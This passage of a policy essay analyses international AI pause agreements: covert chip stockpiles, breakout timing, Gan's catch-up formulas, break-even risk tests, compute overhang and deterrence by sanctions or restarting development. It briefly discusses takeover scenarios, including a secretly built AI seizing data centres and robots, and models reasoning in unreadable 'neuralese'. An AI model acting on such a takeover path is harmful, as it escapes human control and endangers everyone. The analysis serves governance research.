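In Gan's model, a follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace at the same level of capability, and learning from the leader raises that to about 71%. But it can't copy what the leader has not yet discovered, so once it passes a leader that has stopped, it falls back to 13%. In one of Gan's examples, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Gan's follower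 is an entire national programme only six months behind, so a small hidden cluster would probably do worse.

How much a cheater can learn therefore depends heavily on what other countries are still allowed to discover. A full halt would leave little new to copy, while Plan A's public research would offer a cheater much more, even though the plan relies mainly on larger data centres for progress. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, researchers publish a breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model pick up new abilities while people are using it. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators and outside assessors are alarmed. The idea is already public by the time regulators discuss it, and the scenario calls such a breakthrough a "huge gift" to any covert project.

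A stolen model could help a secret project much more than a published idea could. Under Plan A, legal AI systems match top human experts by 2035, and the reader who questioned the 2044 date also asked why the secret project couldn't start from those systems and do only the remaining work. Plan A would keep the weights in secure data centres and watch for anyone using legal models to do forbidden research. If either safeguard failed, the project could skip much of the 14 years, so the estimate of more than a decade depends on computer security as well as on chips.

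Another reader worried that a secret project might find a completely different method, modelled on the brain. This reader estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100, so the hidden chips could run many brain-like systems if anyone knew how to build them. One author replied that such jumps have been rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a good reason to consider the discovery unlikely in any given year, but the risk would accumulate over a ban meant to last for decades.

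### Whether cheaters would be less careful

A secret team has strong reasons to hurry. Inspectors could discover it at any time, and any chips it uses for safety experiments can't be used to get ahead. Its staff can't easily ask outside experts to check their work. If they find a dangerous fault in their own models, they might not publish a warning because it would reveal the project, and other developers might then repeat the mistake.

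Governments might knowingly accept the extra danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. It also warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everybody because any of them can go ahead alone. A ban could make this worse, because developers who take the danger seriously are the most likely to comply.

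But a slow project also has more time to learn about safety than a laboratory in a race. Even at the slow rate of learning Gan gives the follower, five years would cut the project's hazard at any given level of capability to about 8% of what it would have been. That estimate is surely too optimistic, because in the model safety research never gets harder and half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute. Still, a team that takes ten years to build a dangerous system can read ten years of other people's safety research, if the agreement keeps that research public and the team cares enough to use it.

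### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows how likely a successful secret project must be before a ban does more harm than good. Let q be the chance that a secret project builds the dangerous system first. Let r_c be the risk of catastrophe if it does, r_p the risk if the pause holds, and r_0 the risk with no agreement. The ban lowers the total risk if

q·r_c + (1 − q)·r_p < r_0

When r_c is greater than r_p, this is the same as

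q < (r_0 − r_p) / (r_c − r_p)

As an illustration, suppose the risk is 60% with a secret winner, 10% with a kept pause and 40% with no agreement. Gan also uses the last two values as illustrations, in a game between two governments. The break-even value of q is then 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so the ban would reduce the risk even if a secret project were slightly more likely than not to win.

One of Plan A's authors put the chance that a project would secretly reach AI better than top experts before 2040 at around 10%. To count toward q, the project would also have to go on to reach superintelligence. If q were 10%, the ban would lower the risk from 40% to 15%. If nobody could cheat, it would lower the risk to 10%, so secret cheating would remove a sixth of the ban's benefit.

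| Assumption | r_0 | r_p | r_c | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| A secret winner almost always causes a catastrophe | 40% | 10% | 90% | 38% |
| The pause achieves little | 40% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| AI is fairly safe without an agreement | 15% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| An open race is extremely dangerous | 80% | 10% | 90% | 88% |
| A secret winner is no more dangerous than a race | 40% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

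Much of the disagreement about bans is about r_0, the risk without an agreement. People who expect an open race to end in disaster, as MIRI does, have little to lose if a cheater wins, so they can support a ban that is quite likely to fail. Someone who puts r_0 at 15% would need q to be below 10% to support a ban, and even Plan A does not express that much confidence in its own proposal. Better inspections, or more of the whistleblowing and intelligence work that Scher recommends, would lower q but would not settle how dangerous AI is.

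A low r_c is also defensible. In Gan's game, the risk is 20% when one country advances alone, which is half the risk when both advance, because only one programme can go wrong. If r_c is 20%, the ban reduces the risk even if a secret project is certain to win. However, the test counts only catastrophes. A government that fears domination by a rival would also count the case where the cheater succeeds in controlling its AI, and would then set r_c much higher.

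The test also leaves out the chance that the agreement collapses openly. The same author put the chance that the deal would dissolve or weaken significantly by 2040 at about 50%. Suppose the chances are 10% for a secret winner, 50% for an open collapse and 40% for a kept pause. If the collapse leads to a race with the original 40% risk, the total risk is 30%, which is still lower than without a ban. If unused chips and algorithms raise the risk of that later race to 60%, the total is 40% and the ban has not reduced the risk. On these numbers, open collapse threatens the value of a ban more than secret cheating does, though safety research done before the collapse would help.

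### When everyone else has given up their chips

A participant in the AI Futures Project's thread proposed a more drastic agreement, in which governments would destroy many existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The participant thought that if the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train cutting-edge AI again. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more.

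A secret project with 100,000 chips would be slow both under Plan A and after a general dismantling. By the square-root rule, it would need about 32 years to make a year's worth of the earlier progress, and perhaps longer after a dismantling, when there would be fewer new ideas to copy. But other countries could do more about it under Plan A. The world would have 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, or 600,000 for each hidden one, so law-abiding countries would have far more AI with which to look for the project, defend themselves or overtake it. After a general dismantling, the project's 100,000 chips might be the largest AI cluster on Earth.

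In one scenario for such a world, it is 2040 and negotiations about restarting AI are dragging on. Since 2030, the secret project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient, which requires a gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, well below the recent rate. The project is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within another few years.

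The participant was less worried. Without replacements, the project's chips would probably have failed by then, and the participant thought espionage was more than 70% likely to have exposed it. Even a very capable AI would need robots, factories and more chips, and people would notice someone building them in a world that had given up advanced computing. In Plan A, a secretly built AI could instead try to take over a few percent of the existing data centres and robots. The participant made an exception for a superintelligence powerful enough to build an invincible army in a basement.

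A cheater in a world that has dismantled its industry therefore has fewer rivals but also less to seize. Which effect matters more depends on how much a superintelligence could do without industry, and the author did not think the answer was obvious.

The participant also expected the United States and China to be too frightened of AI to try a secret project. Another person in the thread objected that each country could still gain power by slightly exceeding the agreed limit, and that if both feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit but have the same reason to exceed it. The participant answered that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating.

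### What suspicion can do

A government that would prefer to honour its commitments still has to decide whether its rival is doing the same. Suspicion makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the basic version of Gan's game without monitoring, but it matters to leaders who are more afraid of a secret project. Suppose they think that a country advancing alone runs a 40% risk of catastrophe instead of Gan's 20%. His formulas, which combine survival, control over the technology and costs, then give these payoffs:

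| | The rival keeps the pause | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| This country keeps the pause | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| This country cheats | 2.2 | 1.0 |

These leaders would rather keep the pause as long as they trust their rival. If they believe there is a probability p that the rival is cheating, keeping the pause is worth 2.5(1 − p) + 0.4p and cheating is worth 2.2(1 − p) + 1.0p. The two are equal when p is one third. Above that, they would cheat even if the rival were innocent, and a rival that discovered their project would have a good reason to start its own. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that a country that races openly makes its opponents more likely to race too.

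According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that the project lacked caution mainly because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project accepted, for instance, a small risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Western views of Chinese AI show signs of the same error, according to the paper. When DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in early 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that ordinary trends could have predicted the model's performance. The paper recommends that any government-led AI project have a division that tracks China's real progress through electricity use, chip smuggling and lists of important researchers.

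In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build transformative AI, and found that the risk of disaster tends to rise as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

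A version with two teams shows why. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the higher score, capability minus safety, wins, and the loser gets nothing. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team chooses a safety level of 0, and the stronger team chooses one only as high as its lead in capability. That lead averages one third, so the average risk is 67%.

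That average combines close races, in which the winner takes almost no precautions, with uneven ones, in which it can be careful and still win. A hidden project moving at 7% of the old pace would normally be far behind, and a government that knew this would have little reason to rush. Accurate information should therefore reduce the danger when the rival is weak, but could increase it when the rival is close to winning. The danger also depends on the value of winning. According to Gan, Emery-Xu and colleagues studied in 2024 how risk depends on both what countries know about each other's capabilities and how decisive the race is. None of these racing models includes an agreement that better information could help enforce.

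### A supervised project for comparison

During a long ban, governments would gradually lose the ability to judge what a cheater could achieve. Nobody would be working legally at the frontier, so nobody could say with much confidence what 100,000 or 500,000 chips might produce after ten years of secret research. MIRI's technical governance team has discussed a possible remedy, in which the international authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as they thought a cheater might have, and use the results to judge how worried to be.

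The team member who described the idea had mixed feelings about it. It resembles companies hiring people to attack their own computer systems to find weaknesses before attackers do, but it could also lead the authorities to build something dangerous while chasing a project that does not exist. The team member also argued that a ban would be unnecessary if international supervision could make the development of superintelligence safe, and left the question to negotiators.

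The strongest objection is that an accurate copy of a secret project would become dangerous at about the same time as the original. The authorities could give the copy fewer chips, but under the square-root rule, a tenth of the compute would slow it to about a third of the pace, and they would have to guess the rest of the original's progress. A safer version might test new algorithms only on small models and estimate how much they would help at a larger scale. This would miss algorithms that help only in large training runs, and the tests would still produce research that someone could steal.

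Sharing the results could also encourage cheating. Learning that hidden chips achieve very little would reassure governments that were close to cheating out of fear. But if the results showed that 100,000 chips are enough, every government would know that a secret project was worth trying. The authorities could not know beforehand which result they would get.

Such a project is less necessary under Plan A because companies keep working at the frontier in public until at least 2035. Anyone could estimate what a cheater might do with the published methods and a given number of chips. Under MIRI's agreement, the authorities would have to either accept growing uncertainty about what a cheater could do or do some of the research they had forbidden.

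## How the cost of defection depends on its date

A government that cheats in the first month of an agreement has different chips, different ideas to copy and different safety research to draw on than one that cheats in the tenth year. Time tends to weaken a covert project, because it has only the chips the government managed to hide, and these gradually fail. In a breakout, a country turns its declared data centres back to forbidden training, and this tends to become more effective with time because the country can use everything it has legally built since the agreement began.

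### Stockpiling before the agreement

A state can prepare to cheat before an agreement takes effect, when storing chips in unrecorded locations breaks no treaty. Advance notice makes this easy. American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rules took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Governments would probably take longer than that to negotiate a pause, and much of the negotiation would be public. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold in the year before the signing, manufacturers would have sold 60% of all existing chips during that year, when any government planning to cheat already knew a pause was coming. Inspectors would at least have recent sales records for those chips.

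A stockpile does little harm at first. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents needs about 14 years to make one year of progress at the pace before the deal. The danger depends on how close AI was to automating its own research when the governments signed. If the laboratories were two years from that point, the project would need 28 years to reach it. If they were three months away, it would need three and a half years, and its chips might last that long. One Plan A author sees this as a reason to hurry, because he thinks a deal that starts a year before AI can fully automate coding looks very good in this respect, and an earlier one even better.

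A project that began this early could draw only on the safety research that existed at the signing, plus whatever other countries published afterwards.

### How long a leader stays ahead after stopping

An early breakout is most useful to a country that is behind, because it can copy the leader's existing work while the leader is halted. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. China's progress would slow because much of it builds on American work, and a halted United States would produce nothing new to copy.

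Gan turns this reasoning into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability, a the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. After the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

To solve this, add the constant a/δ to the gap and call the sum y. Since a + δG equals δy, the equation becomes dy/dt = −δy, which means that y shrinks by the same proportion every month:

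y(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt)

Here G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. The follower draws level when G is zero, and at that moment y equals a/δ. Putting a/δ on the left-hand side and rearranging gives e^(δT*) = 1 + δG₀/a, where T* is the catch-up time. Taking logarithms gives

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, with u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares how much the follower gains from copying with how much it gains from its own research at the moment of the halt.

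Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace at one unit of progress a month, so the gap is six units. If u is 3.9, about 0.8 of each month's unit comes from copying and about 0.2 from the follower's own research. Then δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133, and T* is ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months. The follower closes almost 70% of the gap in the first six months. By then it has much less left to copy, so its speed has fallen by more than half and the rest of the gap takes another six months. A follower that copied nothing would continue at one unit a month and catch up in six months.

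The 12 months is an input to Gan's model. He took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and calculated what share of the follower's progress would have to come from copying, a share nobody has measured. It is about 80% with a six-month lead, but would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

If copying matters this much, a leader can gain time by protecting its secrets. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which tighter chip controls might do, extends it to 13.5 months. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed development and rushed to improve security, because at present China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it.

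### Why the same lead gives less time later

Gan assumes that compute keeps growing while both countries observe the pause, as it would if factories kept supplying chips for existing models. Compute doubles every six months in his model, so under the square-root rule a research programme could move twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Neither country uses that capacity for capability research while it complies, so the gap between their best models stays the same. But a follower that defected later in the pause would need much less time to complete its own share of the work than one that defected at the start.

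In the example above, a doubles after a year, so u falls from 3.9 to 1.95 and the catch-up time falls to 8.2 months. After two years, u is about 0.98 and the catch-up time is 5.1 months. Gan's full model also lets the follower speed up as its models improve and its compute grows during the catch-up. It gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The result hardly depends on the length of takeoff, since doubling it to 36 months raises the two-year figure only to 5.80.

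An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can become too slow later, even if it detects breakouts just as quickly. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a breakout. If the follower breaks out on the first day, the leader can still restart while it is ahead, but if the follower breaks out at month 12, it will have overtaken the leader before anyone finds out.

These figures describe a whole national programme. A covert project's stock of hidden chips does not grow during a pause, so its catch-up time would stay the same, or lengthen as chips failed, unless better algorithms leaked to it. If an agreement froze every country's compute, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would remain 12 months however long the pause lasted.

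### Evenly matched rivals

Between countries of equal capability, a rival that breaks out is ahead at once. The important question is then how long it needs to build a decisive lead. For this case Gan gives the formula

τ = (1/γ)·ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)·e^(−γd)]

Here τ is the time the rival needs and d is the month it breaks out. Δ is the size of a decisive lead, expressed as the progress a full-speed programme makes in the first Δ months of takeoff. γ is the growth rate of research speed, which is ln 2/12 a month if speed doubles every year.

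If Δ is 12 months and γ is 0.0578 per month, e^(γΔ) is 2, and subtracting 1 leaves 1. At month 24, e^(−γd) is 1/4. The logarithm is therefore ln 1.25, or 0.223, and dividing it by γ gives 3.86 months. Progress that would have taken the rival 12 months from the first day takes less than four months when it starts two years later, because the rival starts four times as fast and keeps accelerating.

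The table gives the number of months a country needs to draw level, or to build a decisive lead if the two start equal.

| Month of the breakout | Follower six months behind that relies on copying | Follower six months behind with the leader's compute and no copying | Equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

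A strong follower is more dangerous than a weak one that depends on copying, even when both are six months behind, because the strong follower does not slow down as it closes the gap. The last column depends on a guess about how large a lead is decisive. If a six-month lead were decisive, the rival would need six months to gain it at the start of the pause and only 1.7 months after two years.

### Overhang and "dry tinder"

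More compute would also speed up a breakdown when nobody is trying to catch up. In July 2026, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compared Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Plan A lets data centres expand from 2030, so an explosion that began after the deal collapsed would have far more compute to draw on.

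Forethought's calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Compute grows about fivefold a year at first, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033, and then more slowly, growing by about another factor of 100 by 2040. Each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After two tenfold rises, an explosion following a breakdown in 2033 would be about 25 (5²) times faster than one following a breakdown in 2030. After four, in 2040, it would be about 625 (5⁴) times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

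The figure for 2040 is very sensitive to its inputs. The ends of the AI Futures Project's range for compute growth after 2033 would make the explosion about 240 or 1,600 times faster. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would be only 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040.

Some steps also take time no matter how many chips are available. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that if researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt turned out, more compute does not bring the result sooner. To fit a year of progress into a day, a project would have to avoid almost every such delay, with no time to test its ways of avoiding them. That makes the 14-hour figure hard to believe, but an explosion lasting a month or two would still be much faster than governments usually act.

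The overhang also includes software. A cheater could immediately use every published algorithm that the governments had banned as too dangerous. As the 2030s went on, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would. The AI Futures Project accepts that an international agreement could leave a lot of spare compute and that takeoff could be very fast if the agreement dissolved. Plan A therefore includes a threat to destroy a cheater's data centres (discussed below).

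China would also be much better placed to win a race after a late collapse than after an early one. According to Forethought, the United States has about 80% of the world's compute before the deal in the scenario and China has 8%. By 2040 the build-up has changed their shares to 35% and 20%, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one. Public research also removes most of the American lead in algorithms. Forethought considers Chinese dominance a dire prospect, but it thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

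Gan's model also has an overhang, though he does not use the term. After a 36-month pause, research moves eight times as fast as it would have at the beginning, so the 18-month takeoff takes only 3.6 months. This happens even if everybody keeps the pause until its last day, so a planned restart would need its own limit on the speed of research.

### What makes a late breach less harmful

The later an agreement breaks down, the longer researchers have had to prepare. In Gan's model, a three-year mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 78 percentage points. Of those points, 53 come from the first year, 20 from the second and only 5 from the third. A breach on the first day therefore puts nearly all of the benefit at risk, while a breach at the end of the second year leaves most of it in place, apart from any danger added by the cheater's head start.

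Gan's model cannot show whether this outweighs the overhang, because in his hazard equation speed alone does not increase the total danger of training. But Forethought thinks a faster explosion is more dangerous.

A rough comparison of the two effects assumes that the danger of a breakdown rises in proportion to the speed of the explosion it could cause. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety research divides the danger by about 2.8, so the danger grows only in years when the potential speed of an explosion rises by more than that factor. The last column of the table assumes that only half of what researchers learn still applies to the more capable systems that a breakdown would produce.

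| Growth of compute | Yearly change in speed | Yearly change in danger | Yearly change in danger if half the knowledge carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's model (fourfold a year) | × 2.0 | × 0.7 | × 1.2 |
| Plan A, 2030 to 2033 (fivefold a year) | × 3.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.8 |
| Plan A, 2034 to 2040 (about 1.6-fold a year) | × 1.4 | × 0.5 | × 0.8 |

On these assumptions, a breakdown of Plan A would be most dangerous around the end of 2033, when the rapid build-up has just finished, and less dangerous each year after that. That decline depends on steady progress in safety research. If useful discoveries became rarer, as Bostrom expects, the danger might hardly fall.

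In an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a single laboratory whose probability of catastrophe is 75% without a pause. A 12-month pause at the beginning of takeoff lowers that probability by 60 percentage points if everything learned remains useful, and by 44 points if half the knowledge is lost as capability rises from the beginning of takeoff to the end.

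That paper also shows that the value of a pause depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. With ordinary safety research, a short pause reduces the total danger only if it starts in the first 15.9 months of the 18-month takeoff. After that, waiting adds more danger than it removes, because the models already in use are so dangerous and so little development remains to be made safer. The result could change if stronger models made safety research much more productive. But a late halt would also leave a covert project very little to do. A project that needs 14 years to make a year's worth of progress could finish the last two months of takeoff in about two years and four months, if it started with a copy of the most advanced model.

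Time is mostly a disadvantage for a covert project that starts from further back, because its chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. IFP reports that earlier generations of AI chips stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. An old chip computes as fast as it ever did, so falling behind matters only if legal developers keep getting better chips. If an agreement stopped chip production, a stockpile would lose value only through wear. Wear would slow the project only gradually, because under the square-root rule a project that lost half its chips would still progress at 71% of its former speed.

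A slow project also has to stay hidden for longer. If investigators had a 15% chance of finding it each year, a 14-year project would have only about a 10% chance of staying secret to the end. Their methods might also improve. One of Plan A's authors says that by 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and AI inspectors that protect private information have made governments very confident that no covert project exists.

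Better detection helps less against a breakout in declared data centres, where monitors are already present. A country that broke out there would rely on getting far enough ahead before anyone could respond.

### Cheating just before a scheduled end

If a pause has a fixed end date, a follower that defects too late cannot catch up before the leader restarts. In Gan's 36-month example, the latest a follower can defect and still catch up is month 31.8, when the catch-up time and the remaining pause are both 4.2 months. Interpolating between his figures puts the cutoff at about month 16 or 17 of a 24-month pause. In a 12-month pause, a follower that defected on the first day would catch up just as the pause ended.

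Near the end of a pause, governments and companies would have more to gain from preparing for the restart. The AI Futures Project warns that during a temporary halt companies might stockpile training data, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A government could also prepare the code for its first large training run and begin that run a few weeks early. It would gain only a small head start, and by then safety research would be almost as advanced as the pause could make it. But each participant can foresee this and has a reason to start slightly before the others, so the pause might in practice end before its official date. An agreement that ends when its members meet a condition has no known last month, though they may disagree about whether they have met it.

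In Gan's baseline, even a follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause reaches the final milestone second. A breakout by the follower therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use its better models against its rival before either side reaches that milestone.

| Date of the breach | Who gains most | How fast | Safety research by then |
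|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | A state that has early warning and can hide chips | Very slowly, at about 14 years for a year's progress with 500,000 hidden chips | Only what exists at the signing |
| Early in the pause | The follower, which can copy from a leader that has stopped | About 12 months to draw level | Very little beyond that |
| After several years | Any country with plenty of compute, and China more than before under Plan A | Under six months after two years in Gan's model, and perhaps weeks by 2033 under Plan A | Several years' work, some of which may not apply to stronger systems |
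| Just before a scheduled end | Nobody by much, unless a short head start is decisive | Too late for the follower to draw level | Nearly all that the pause will produce |

An early breach harms safety research the most, but a late one may be worse for everything else. The difference depends largely on how much compute the agreement allows countries to build.

### Freezing compute or freezing software

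Forethought leans towards freezing compute instead of software, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better software. Without a growing stock of chips, a breakdown would be slower, and governments would find it easier to pause again if something went wrong.

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also wants to concentrate on chips, but doubts that today's models are close to causing an intelligence explosion, because they learn difficult new skills only through slow retraining. The commenter worries instead that these models fund an enormous stock of chips, which would make any later breakthrough more dangerous, whoever achieved it.

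Forethought admits that progress through compute is probably safer in itself. With plenty of chips, developers can use very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language. Better software might instead produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. But Forethought argues that people will eventually have to learn to align such models, and could use the safer systems they already have to help develop them.

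Freezing compute would also help covert projects, which can copy software but not data centres. If training efficiency tripled every year and a covert project could copy every improvement, each hidden chip could after ten years do the work of 59,000 at the start. With a yearly gain of 1.4 times, it could do the work of about 29. Under Plan A, the legal data centres would soon dwarf any hidden stockpile, but they would also make a breakout much faster. The choice between the two depends partly on whether governments fear covert projects or breakouts more.

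Forethought suggests that developers could reduce the leaks by improving their security, favouring algorithms that work only with large amounts of compute, and designing their software for particular chips so that it runs badly on a covert project's hardware. A reader of Forethought's newsletter was not persuaded. The reader thought software progress was much less predictable, because somebody might discover a method that learns from far less data. The reader also thought it was harder to govern, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which research was acceptable, whereas large amounts of compute are fairly easy to control.

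Forethought answers that governments should begin with the option that is easier to reverse. If they start with software and cannot align the resulting models, they can still build more data centres, but if they start with data centres and cannot monitor them well enough, they will have to destroy an enormous amount of valuable property. This is a good argument against building data centres rapidly, but starting with software keeps the options open only if developers can keep their methods secret.

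The AI Futures Project considers the question open. In its discussion thread, a co-author of Plan A ranked a version that mainly restricts compute among about five plans that can compete with the published one. Governments could also freeze both compute and software. That would leave a cheater the least to exploit, whenever it defected, but it would rule out the more capable AI that Plan A proposes to use for safety research.

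### The break-even test for an early and a late breach

In the earlier example of the break-even test, the risk of catastrophe was 40% without an agreement (r_0), 10% if everyone kept to the pause (r_p) and 60% if someone cheated successfully (r_c).

An r_c of 60% is a reasonable illustration for an early breach, but the figure could be lower or higher for a late one. A 60% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.92. r_c would fall to 37% if safety research had outpaced the overhang and halved that hazard, and rise to 84% if the overhang had outpaced safety research and doubled it.

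The table shows how likely a successful breach can be before the agreement does more harm than good. "No limit" means the agreement reduces the risk even if a breach is certain.

| Breach | r_c | If r_0 is 15% | If r_0 is 40% | If r_0 is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 10% | 60% | No limit |
| Late, after research has halved the hazard | 37% | 19% | No limit | No limit |
| Late, after the overhang has doubled the hazard | 84% | 7% | 41% | 95% |

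The overhang matters most to people who think r_0 is low. As Forethought points out, if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the agreement could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

In practice an agreement has to survive both periods. If q_e and q_l are the chances that it ends in an early or a late breach, and r_e and r_l are the risks that follow, the agreement reduces the total risk when

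q_e·(r_e − r_p) + q_l·(r_l − r_p) < r_0 − r_p

With an r_0 of 40%, a pause that no one breached would lower the risk by 30 percentage points. A 10% chance of an early breach reduces that benefit by 5 points. A 30% chance of a late breach reduces it by another 22 points if the overhang has doubled the hazard, leaving a benefit of about 3 points, but by only 8 points if research has halved the hazard.

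The test counts a catastrophe in 2040 as equal to one in 2030, although people would have had ten more years to live. It also leaves out dangers that don't come from AI. Astral Codex Ten notes that the risk from AI falls as alignment research continues, while the cumulative risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might help prevent keeps growing. Another year of pause is worthwhile only if that year's safety research removes more risk than the year adds through extra overhang, the chance of a collapse and these other dangers.

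## Whether the threat of a response deters cheating

A rival's threat to respond can deter a government from cheating only if the rival would carry out the threat, and do so in time to spoil the gains from cheating. The rival's main options are to impose sanctions, restart its own AI programme, sabotage the cheater's programme or destroy the cheater's data centres.

### Sanctions

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests similar measures for disputes over risky research, including tariffs, tighter export controls and exclusion from the Olympics. These threats are believable because a government can carry them out with fairly little harm to itself and can withdraw them later. That makes them useful when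 inspectors have found something suspicious that may turn out to be innocent.

A chip embargo is probably too weak to stop a breakout, because the country already has the chips it needs and would lose only those it would have acquired later. In Gan's model, halving the growth of a follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to just 13.3. An embargo would hardly affect a covert project either, since the agreement would already have cut off its supply of new chips.

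Sanctions should work better against smaller countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in most other states and suppress dangerous projects in the rest. But if one of the two leaders cheats, the other has to punish a major trading partner without the help of the coalition's second most important member.

### Restarting one's own programme

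A country that discovers a breach can also end its own pause. Gan works out when this threat is enough to keep both sides from cheating. In his game, two governments have agreed to pause, and each can secretly advance instead. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them advances alone. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

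| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the rival does not respond | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these values for illustration and says no evidence guides the ones for survival and control.

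With these payoffs, a country's threat to restart development if its rival cheats is credible. If the country learns of the cheating in time, restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0, while waiting gives it 0.6. Restarting regains half the control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but it also adds 0.6 in development costs and loses the country 0.2 because its survival is less likely.

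The next step is to find how much monitoring would deter a cheater. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and w the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw). In that case the cheater gets 3.2, and otherwise it ends up in a race worth 1.0. Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

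3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2·e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5. Dividing by 2.2 and taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), which is 0.383. The monitoring needed is therefore

m ≥ 0.383/w

Each government gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing but loses 27m to monitoring, where m is the number of findings a month, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring can deter cheating within this limit only if 0.383/w is no more than 1.5/27, which requires a response window, w, of at least 6.89 months.

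At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, and an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, is enough to deter cheating. The window then shrinks because compute keeps growing. By month 18, deterrence takes 0.054 findings a month, and the monitoring this requires reduces each country's payoff to 1.04, barely more than it would get from racing. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring would still be technically possible, but it would reduce each country's payoff to 0.70, so both would rather race.

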